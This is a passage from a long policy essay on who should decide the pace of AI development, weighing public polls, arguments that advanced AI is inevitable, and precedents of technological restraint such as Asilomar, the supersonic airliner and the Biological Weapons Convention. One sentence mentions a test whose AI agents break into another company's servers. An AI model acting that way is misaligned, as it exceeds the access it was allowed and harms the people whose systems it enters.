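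In March 2024, Irish voters rejected constitutional amendments on family and care, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting no, respectively. Both amendments began as recommendations from a citizens' assembly, although the government changed the wording. Referendums can reveal such a gap between a proposal and what voters will accept, which is a good reason for Landemore to include them, but no existing body could hold one for the whole world.

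### What polls find

Polls are a weaker form of consent than a vote, but they cover far more people than an assembly. The polls below, all of American adults, come from YouGov, the research group Rethink Priorities, the Pew Research Center, Gallup (with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

| Pollster | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
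|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023; 20,810 | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% support |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 | Much the same question, in more neutral wording | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Pew | August 2024; 5,410 | Whether the government will go too far or not far enough in regulating AI | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup | April–May 2025; 3,128 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
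| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025; 2,000 | Whether and when developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never |

The two polls from April 2023 show how much wording matters. YouGov first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain some of the difference, and 20% of its respondents were neutral. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone proved it safe. Gallup's question mentioned one drawback, slower development, but not the one American politicians raise most often, losing the lead over China.

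People can support AI regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In Pew's survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

These surveys predate the events of 2026. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans now call it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. Frazier wrote in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (October 2026) that demand had surged in recent months, but warned that polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge particular proposals. In the November exit poll, voters ranked AI and data centres below four other issues, so many people who want rules may not vote on the issue.

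### The objection to rule by small groups

Neither PauseAI nor any other campaign would have the right to halt AI development by itself, however well its members understood the danger, because a few thousand people would be deciding for patients who want new medicines and for countries that want to grow richer. That objection applies to someone who sabotages a data centre. It is no reason to tell people to stop protesting, because a campaigner who signs a letter or lobbies a legislator is asking others to decide.

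It applies more strongly to the executives who now choose the speed, because their decisions take effect without anyone else's agreement. Obsolete says of the race to build machines that can replace human workers, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." The first claim is true, and the polls give some support to the second, though none asked people to choose between a permanent ban and all the benefits they might lose.

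Companies sometimes consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a model should follow, and Landemore says the model trained on their answers was less biased in some areas. Obsolete calls such exercises "market research", since the company decides what to ask and whether to use the answers. The participants had no say over whether Anthropic should build Claude's successor.

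An executive could fairly reply that selling a chatbot people choose to use isn't governing anyone, but that reply doesn't cover a test whose agents break into another company's servers. The objection to executives deciding for everyone else also applies when they agree among themselves to slow down, as Gomez argued against Amodei's plan. Slowing down may be safer, but agreeing to it privately gives them no more right to make that decision.

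### Whether stopping needs more consent than continuing

In the United States, a company can start a training run without asking anyone, while a law to stop it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. People who defend this arrangement argue that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others, so whoever wants to restrict them must justify it. This approach works well for most software. Drug law instead puts the burden of justification on the company, because customers can't judge the danger themselves.

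The philosopher Robert Nozick, a firm defender of individual liberty, nevertheless argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society may forbid some risky activities, but should compensate the people whom the ban disadvantages. He reasoned that forbidding every action that might harm someone would leave people unable to do much, while allowing any risk as long as victims receive compensation would make everyone live in fear. If AI caused human extinction, nobody could compensate the victims. A government could compensate a company for a delay, but it could do little for a patient who died waiting for a treatment.

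The amount of agreement a decision needs should therefore depend more on how easily people could reverse it than on whether it means continuing or stopping. A legislature can lift a 90-day pause, so an ordinary majority should be enough to impose one, provided it lapses unless members vote to renew it. A 20-year ban should need broader agreement because it would affect people too young to vote on it now. Building a system that its makers aren't sure they can control should also need broader agreement, because no later vote could undo a failure, but at present only the company building it has to approve.

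## The arguments that AI development is inevitable, and the replies

It matters who should decide the pace of AI development only if somebody can change it. Many people think nobody can, because they regard advanced AI as inevitable. That word covers at least four claims:

- *Eventually*: someone will at some point build AI that can do nearly all human work, perhaps centuries from now.
- *Soon*: someone will build it within a few years.
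- *In its present form*: it will be much like what companies are building now, a general-purpose model that acts on its own and replaces workers.
- *Whatever anyone does*: no person, company or government can affect when it arrives.

Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the others. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but medicine still affects when. Amodei asked for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, so he could accept the first claim in full, and only the last would make his plan pointless.

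### A fixed order of inventions

*Do Machines Make History?*, by the American economist Heilbroner (1967), is a classic defence of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic. Heilbroner argued that societies acquire technologies in a fixed order, and could not reach the steam mill before the hand mill or nuclear power before electricity. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance.

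He said the order depends on what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large, precisely made iron cylinders. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton were still struggling to fit a piston to a cylinder.

Applied to AI, the argument is that each technology depends on earlier ones, and the ones AI depends on now exist, so AI comes next. Heilbroner himself gave the best reply, which is that the order of inventions doesn't determine when they arrive. He thought his sequence applied only to societies that wanted to develop such technology, and that rewards and public policy partly determined its direction. Engineers in France and England tried making goods from interchangeable parts before Americans did, but the method didn't catch on there because government support and market demand were too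 weak. In the United States, the government supported the method and high wages encouraged its use.

Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism". He thought machines seemed to drive history mainly in a period when markets had freed technical change but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". That describes frontier AI in 2026 fairly well, but people can strengthen those institutions. The political scientist Bruce Bimber was more critical of determinism, concluding that a strict version, with law-like links from technology to society, would be implausible, according to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*.

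### The claim that AI's future is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, go much further than Heilbroner. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the valley floor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

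1. Inventors find a technology soon after its prerequisites exist.
2. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage, and a larger one than AI that only assists them.
4. Therefore someone will build AI that replaces workers, and everyone else can choose only whether to hurry it along.

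The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is hard to test. Drago complains in *Technocalvinism* that the Mechanize founders can explain away any exception by saying that a technology's advantage was decisive if people built it and wasn't if they did without it. Barnett and colleagues do discuss human cloning as an apparent exception, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage, and that a single generation of restraint proves little. That is a reasonable point about cloning, but a test fair to both sides would have to define a decisive advantage before looking at which technologies people built.

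Even if all its premises are true, the argument doesn't show that the date of AI's arrival is fixed. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which engineers couldn't do if the date were fixed. The invitation also shows what their company, Mechanize, stands to gain if readers agree. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu left Epoch AI, which he had co-founded, to start Mechanize, the head of PauseAI's American branch called him a traitor. None of this makes the argument wrong, and Besiroglu also worked on the estimate of algorithmic progress that critics of compute caps rely on.

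### Whether AI must take its present form

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their third premise with cleaning. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present. They argue that full automation will eventually outcompete tools that assist workers, because those tools always need a worker.

Drago replies that people can change which technology is competitive. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal. Governments and investors supported them anyway because they saw the harm coal was doing, and the new sources became cheap enough to compete. He wants people to invest in the same way in AI that assists workers, while those workers still have money to spend on it. This is *differential technological development*, which means speeding up a safer technology relative to a more dangerous one. The comparison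 is weaker if AI that assists workers will always cost more than AI that replaces them. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, but a firm that keeps a worker has to keep paying a wage.

History gives some reason to think AI could be designed in several ways. *Technological inevitability* (2008) summarises the historian Thomas Hughes's finding that engineers could have turned the same electrical science into different systems. *No True Scotland* draws a similar lesson from premodern societies, where technology took more varied paths than people tend to assume. Neither shows that a safer form of AI would be as capable. But the claim that someone will automate this work is much weaker than the claim that they will do it with the systems now under development.

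### Simultaneous invention

The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought it was normal in science for people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. On 14 February 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones at the US patent office. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium.

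One argument for inevitability is that several people usually reach an invention at about the same time, so stopping one of them changes little. This seems right, though limited. If Bell had gone into another business in 1875, people would still have had telephones.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence against relying on one company's restraint, but it also suggests that a common limit could work. Inventors who make the same discovery at about the same time usually have the same published science, the same materials and customers who want the same thing. Frontier AI developers all build on the transformer design and compete for the same chips and investors, so a limit on something they share, such as the supply of chips, would slow them all.

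The examples leave out inventions that came late or not at all. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) recounts that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not build carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, though Drago replies that people there could have used wheelbarrows.

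Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and that short gap supports their claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. But people also decided when the prerequisites would exist. Drago points to Google's decision to publish the transformer and to the donors who funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, expecting no return. His estimate that such choices brought general AI decades closer is a guess, but the chips and the research would certainly have come later if nobody had paid for them.

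### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful claim, the *technological completion conjecture*, in his essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. If advanced AI is such a capability, the conjecture implies that someone will eventually build it unless development stops.

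The conjecture sets no date, so it supports only the first sense of "inevitable". It also assumes that development continues, so a war or a collapse that ended research would prevent the capability from being built without disproving the conjecture. Bostrom noted that the conjecture could be false, because a technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might keep doing research and never develop it.

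A ban on advanced AI could last a long time even if it is almost certain to fail eventually. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 10% chance of failing in each decade. It has a 35% chance of lasting a century (0.9^10), and the average time before it fails is about 100 years. If better inspections cut the chance of failure to 5% a decade, the average rises to 200 years.

Even the claim that a ban will eventually fail assumes that its chance of failure stays constant. Suppose that chance is 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that as countries get used to enforcing the ban. The chance that the ban never fails is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If cheaper chips made cheating easier, the chance of failure would rise instead, and the ban would probably end sooner. These numbers are invented, but anyone who calls advanced AI inevitable in the long run is assuming something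 about how that chance changes.

Grace thinks people who worry about AI often assume that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". But a ten-year delay would matter a great deal to researchers who needed eight years to make AI safe, and to a patient waiting for a cure that AI might have found.

### Competition between countries and companies

Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives what is probably the strongest version of the argument. Historians often reply to determinists that technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He argues that if one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals must adopt it too or lose wealth and territory. Over time, the groups that use the technology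 prevail, even if most people would rather have gone without it.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe used this mechanism to reconcile determinists with the historians who criticise them. Historians who study particular inventions closely find people arguing, making mistakes and choosing between designs. Over centuries and whole continents, competition removes many of the choices that leave a society weaker. The two accounts can both be true because they describe different scales. This weakens the argument as a forecast for AI, because a decision to delay a model by two years falls on the scale where Dafoe leaves room for choice.

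The argument also holds only if the technology makes its owner stronger. Grace observes that the world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because eating sand is in almost nobody's interest. If a government believed that an advanced AI system would probably escape its control, a rival's attempt to build one would give it no added reason to do the same. If it thought the risk was small and the benefit large, the competitive pressure Dafoe describes would apply in full. That pressure is therefore strongest when people are confident that they can control AI, even if they are wrong.

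Dafoe also cites trends so regular that individual choices seem not to matter, such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. But from the 1990s until 2016, chip companies and their suppliers planned that growth together in published industry roadmaps. Steady growth shows that people kept investing and solving problems at a regular pace, but not that they had no choice.

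### Falling costs

Some people accept that governments could control today's frontier developers but think this control can't last. They argue that any given level of AI gets cheaper to build every year, so more people can afford to build it, and eventually somebody no government can stop will be able to.

The costs do fall quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms make training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in about three and a half years and $100,000 in about seven. The fall to $10 million would take 5.4 years at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range and 2.4 years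 at the fast end.

This is a good argument against a limit that never changes, but it doesn't show that limits achieve nothing, because a limit is meant to delay development and would do so until the cost falls. The delay might also last longer than the calculation suggests, because frontier developers do much of the research that makes training cheaper, and a limit on them could slow that research.

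Staying at the frontier has meanwhile become more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The falling cost of reaching a given level of capability mostly lets more people build what the leaders had a few years ago. Whether that is dangerous depends on how capable a model must be to do serious harm, and on whether defences have improved by the time such a model becomes cheap to build.

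### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Forbes identified him in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who runs a company that makes AI hardware. He and a co-author borrowed from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter with a steady supply of energy can arrange itself to absorb and release more of it.

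They argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that use up more *free energy*, the energy available to do work. More intelligent civilisations use more of it, they say, so the universe favours more intelligence, and people who resist AI are resisting physics.

The amount of heat produced doesn't distinguish AI from other uses of electricity. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, and electric heaters drawing the same power would produce as much. England's results concern what physical systems can do under given conditions, and don't predict which machines people will build.

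Thermodynamics also provides little information about speed. At ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, so a diamond could in principle turn into graphite, but a large energy barrier makes the change too slow to matter in practice. Laws and chip shortages aren't literal energy barriers, but the general point still applies. Knowing which way a process tends to go isn't enough to predict when it will happen. A physical tendency also wouldn't make the result good, since buildings tend to decay and people still repair them.

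### "If we do not, someone else will"

Company leaders and engineers rarely appeal to thermodynamics. They more often say that if they don't build advanced AI, someone else will. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. If we stop, someone else will build the same thing at about the same time.
2. The result will be no better than if we had built it, and perhaps worse.
3. Stopping would cost us something.
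4. Therefore we should keep going.

This argument is sound when all three premises are true. If an engineer turns down an ordinary job at a frontier developer, the next applicant may take it. The engineer could still have moral reasons to refuse, as someone might refuse to work for an arms dealer, but refusing would hardly change how fast AI develops.

The first premise is less secure for a company. Suppose five developers are each trying to build the same system. Each would take five years on average alone, with the same chance of success every month. On average, the first success comes after one year. If one developer stops, the average rises to 15 months. If four stop, it rises to five years. If all five stop, nobody builds the system until a sixth developer appears.

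Each of the five companies can truthfully say that if it stopped, someone else would build the system. It doesn't follow that someone would build it if all five stopped. When the replacements are the same few companies making the same argument, they are describing a coordination problem, which is a reason to seek an agreement or a law.

The second premise can fail even if a rival will carry on. Grace made a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between capability and safety. In one version, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe and another 7% chance of permanently locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work but gets half the benefit of the other developer's. The other developer does best to put all its effort into safety and let the rival win, because this makes the rival's system much safer. With other plausible numbers,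 racing is the better choice. Grace warns that her models are probably not very good, but they do show that a rival's AI could be more or less safe even if it is certain to be built.

People also use "we" loosely in this argument. An American who says "if we slow down, China will win" may be speaking for a company, a country or a group of worried researchers. Grace notes that if China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

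### How the belief can make itself true

Merton, the sociologist whom Barnett and colleagues quote on simultaneous invention, also coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, so customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result.

Beliefs about AI can work in a similar way. In the assurance game with invented numbers, a company that would like to slow down should do so only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 70% sure, then reads a persuasive essay on why nobody can stop AI and becomes 60% sure. It now races. Its rival sees this and has more reason to race too, even though neither company has changed its mind about the danger.

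The belief that AI development is inevitable can also discourage people outside the companies from trying to influence it. In *Shells and peripherals*, Schneider quotes the historian Leo Marx, who thought that treating technology as a force with a will of its own "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations". A legislator who thinks AI is unstoppable has little reason to spend a year on a bill to slow it.

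Dafoe answers that campaigners need an accurate idea of what they can change. If competition will counteract their efforts in one place, they should work elsewhere. This is a fair reply, because telling people that coordination is easy would not make it easy, and a self-fulfilling prediction can also be correct for independent reasons.

Some predictions come true only if people believe them, as when customers who expect a run on a sound bank cause one by withdrawing their money. The prediction that AI development is inevitable is partly of this kind. The technology's usefulness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but company leaders' willingness to wait depends heavily on what they expect others to do. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit makes a related objection to Mechanize. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but argues that it could become more so, and that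 a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies.

### Few companies, scarce chips and large sums

One argument against inevitability is that frontier AI needs resources that only a few organisations control. The chipmaker TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that make its most advanced chips, and few AI companies can raise the money for a frontier training run. Governments can find and regulate these companies, and investors can stop funding them, so the pace of AI development depends on the decisions of identifiable people.

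Grace adds that economic pressure is weaker than people assume, because companies and researchers often forgo valuable technologies for years over safety or ethical concerns. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" and believes that limiting it would require less international cooperation than people think. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who publishes *Obsolete*, also disputes that AI development is inevitable. According to the Hoover Institution, the subtitle of his forthcoming book on the AI race ends with "and how to stop it".

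Cost is a weaker barrier to developing AI than the leading companies' budgets suggest, which lends some support to the argument that development is inevitable. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had taken 2,048 Nvidia chips a little under two months and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. The run used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The $5.6 million leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so starting a competitor to DeepSeek would have cost more.

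The other test is *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In November 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models reached various test scores five to 22 months after the best closed ones. In October 2025, it used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months. In January 2026, it estimated a lag of seven months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model three months behind has about 60% of the leader's horizon, and one seven months behind has about 30%.

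Those estimates are almost a year old or older. They compare publicly available models, so they understate how far open models trail the ones frontier developers have internally. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so an open model that matched a public rival after three months might have been seven months behind the best existing model.

A short lag is a serious problem for limits on use, because a safeguard at one company protects people only until an open model catches up. It is less of a problem for limits on training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few organisations can train a leading one, and those that can are mostly large companies with known addresses and big clusters of chips. Including them might double or triple the number of developers a limit has to cover. That makes an agreement harder, especially as many of them are in China, but the total would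 still be small.

It is unclear how far open-weight models would advance if frontier development paused. A pause would slow their developers too if they mostly copy the leaders, but if they can find the next improvement on their own, they would catch up after a few months and keep going. The case that AI development can be delayed is therefore strong for a delay of months, and reasonable for a delay of several years if the limit covers open-weight developers. It does not show that a limit could hold for generations as costs fall.

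### Observations that would count against each side

Drago's charge that the inevitability claim can't be tested also applies to the claim that AI development can be slowed. If a slowdown fails, its supporters can always say that people didn't try hard enough. Each side should say beforehand what would change its mind.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Someone will build advanced AI eventually | Countries keep a ban for several generations while other technology advances |
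| Someone will build it soon | A stated deadline passes, or capability stays flat for two years without any limit on development |
| It will take its present form | AI that assists workers, or some quite different design, wins most of the market at a similar price |
| Nobody can affect when it arrives | A binding limit takes effect, and progress slows clearly at all leading developers, including open-weight ones |
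| People can change the pace | Inspectors confirm that the leading developers have slowed, and others carry on the old trend without them |
| Control over chips gives control over the pace | A developer without access to advanced chips matches the frontier |

The first claim is nearly impossible to test within the lifetime of anyone alive now, which is a reason not to base policy on it. The fourth and fifth could be tested within a few years. If a limit halved the speed of progress, the time horizon would double every eight months instead of every four. After six months, it would have grown 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold. That difference is too small to be sure the limit had worked, because METR's confidence interval for a single model can span a factor of four. After two years, the horizon would have grown eightfold instead of 64-fold, and the difference would be easy to detect.

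The pauses of 2026 refute the claim that nobody can affect anything, since each company that paused decided when its own next model would arrive. They don't show whether the whole industry could slow down, because other developers carried on.

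## What happened when societies held back other technologies

In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop some of the most exciting experiments in their field. Researchers had recently learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms into *recombinant DNA*, which bacteria would copy. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could make people ill.

*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) traces part of the worry about recombinant DNA to Paul Berg of Stanford University, who planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. Microbiologists urged Berg to drop the experiment, and he did in early 1972. By the summer of 1973, combining DNA had become so easy that a scientist at a conference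 remarked, "now we can put together any DNAs we want to".

About a dozen scientists, led by Berg, signed the 1974 letter. They asked other scientists not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Scientists complied even though the signers could not punish anyone who ignored them. One supplier of the necessary enzymes told customers not to use them for these experiments. In Britain, where a smallpox leak from a London laboratory had killed two people the year before, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the work.

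### From Asilomar to the Cambridge city council

In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Some scientists feared that a pause would become a permanent ban, and others feared that governments would impose one if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions to match. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

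*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended going ahead with most recombinant DNA research behind suitable barriers and postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines on 23 June 1976. It had no legal power to regulate anyone, but scientists who broke its rules could lose their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without permission. Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none passed.

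The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, moved faster. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of it. On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 to halt experiments in the two highest containment classes for three months, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the halt by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

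Seven residents, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, met twice a week for four months to hear both sides. Cambridge Day reports that none had experience in biological research. They recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council agreed and passed the ordinance unanimously, with support from Vellucci, who had wanted a ban (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*). Cambridge now has 130 biotechnology companies with permits for biological research, so the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

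Scientists waited about two years for federal guidelines before doing the riskier experiments, then worked under strict rules until NIH began easing them in January 1979. The feared epidemics never occurred. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH advisory committee, wrote a foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who was the agency's director at the time. In it, he estimated that the wait and the rules set research back by two or three years at most.

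This is the best precedent for a pause in AI development, because the scientists stopped before anyone was hurt and used the time to design safeguards. But the evidence soon suggested that the danger was small, so the pause didn't test whether scientists would wait ten years if the danger stayed real and a rival laboratory carried on.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced a programme to build a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract, and the federal government paid most of the development cost. The Nixon administration, Boeing, the aviation unions and many airlines wanted the aircraft, partly because Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union had the Tupolev Tu-144.

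An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a sonic boom that people on the ground hear all along its path. In 1964 the U.S. government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether people would get used to the noise. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with it. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups later joined the campaign. Economists objected to subsidizing supersonic aircraft, and scientists warned that a large fleet of them might damage the ozone layer.

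In March 1971 the US House voted to stop paying for prototypes of Boeing's supersonic airliner, and the Senate agreed, 51 to 46. The government had spent roughly $1 billion, and Boeing laid off thousands of workers. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. That ban was still in place in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

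The United States probably gave up something like Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 but was bought only by the British and French national airlines. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Congress stopped a real programme that powerful people wanted, in the middle of a race with two rivals. But the restraint lasted largely because the aircraft lost money and no private company was willing to pay for one without government help.

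### Genetically modified crops

American and European governments made opposite choices about genetically modified crops in the 1990s. American regulators mostly applied existing food, pesticide and plant-health laws, and farmers began planting modified maize and soybeans on a large scale in 1996. More than 90% of the maize, cotton and soybeans that American farmers plant today are genetically modified.

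The first shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe the same year the British government admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Europeans had little reason to trust official assurances about food. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the crops, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. The EU stopped approving new modified crops in October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the rules were stricter.

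The United States, Canada and Argentina went to the World Trade Organization to challenge the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops, and it ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation within their borders. Seventeen banned it throughout their territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom banned it in part of theirs.

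Unlike the supersonic airliner, genetically modified crops were profitable where governments allowed them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that the crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in poorer countries. Some of the harm from Europe's restrictions fell on other countries. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize as food aid because it was genetically modified, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

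Europe has restricted the growing of genetically modified crops for more than 25 years, which shows that a large market can hold back a technology at home for decades without controlling how fast others improve it. American companies kept developing new crops, and the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. European farmers still import millions of tonnes of modified soybeans a year to feed their animals.

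### Heritable human genome editing

CRISPR, a technique developed in 2012, made it much easier to change a chosen gene. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In 2015 a group of scientists published a letter discouraging any attempt to create such a child. Gizmodo pointed out that the first two people named on it, David Baltimore and Paul Berg, had also signed the 1974 letter. An international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed.

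He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. He had kept the work secret, but several American scientists had known of his plans or suspected them, and none had warned the public. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did but carried no specific criminal penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made such work a specific crime.

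Scientists have reported no further births since. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. Most of those countries adopted their rules without a treaty.

Restraint has been easier because few people need heritable editing. Couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can usually have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. He Jiankui's patients could have avoided infecting their children by having a clinic wash the father's sperm, an established procedure. Pressure to allow heritable editing may grow if it becomes safer or seems likely to make enhancement possible. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to research heritable editing, but said it would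 not try to create a child until it had shown that the method was safe.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his advisers feared that germ weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a scale similar to nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had lobbied officials against the weapons for years and helped persuade the administration. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, took effect in 1975.

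The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it from the start. It set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat and put tens of thousands of people to work on weapons, in some cases using the new recombinant DNA methods. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but Meselson, who knew the subject as well as anyone outside government, found the meat explanation plausible for years. Other countries learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted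 to it in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old weapons sites in December 1991. An assurance game fails this way when neither side can check on the other. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

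The Biological Weapons Convention did some good. Most governments never built biological weapons, and few would now admit to wanting them. But it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, and critics of an AI treaty expect that treaty to fail in the same way.

### Larger sets of cases

These are famous cases, and it is easy to choose examples that support a preferred conclusion. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has compiled a broader working list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, although he warns that many need much more investigation.

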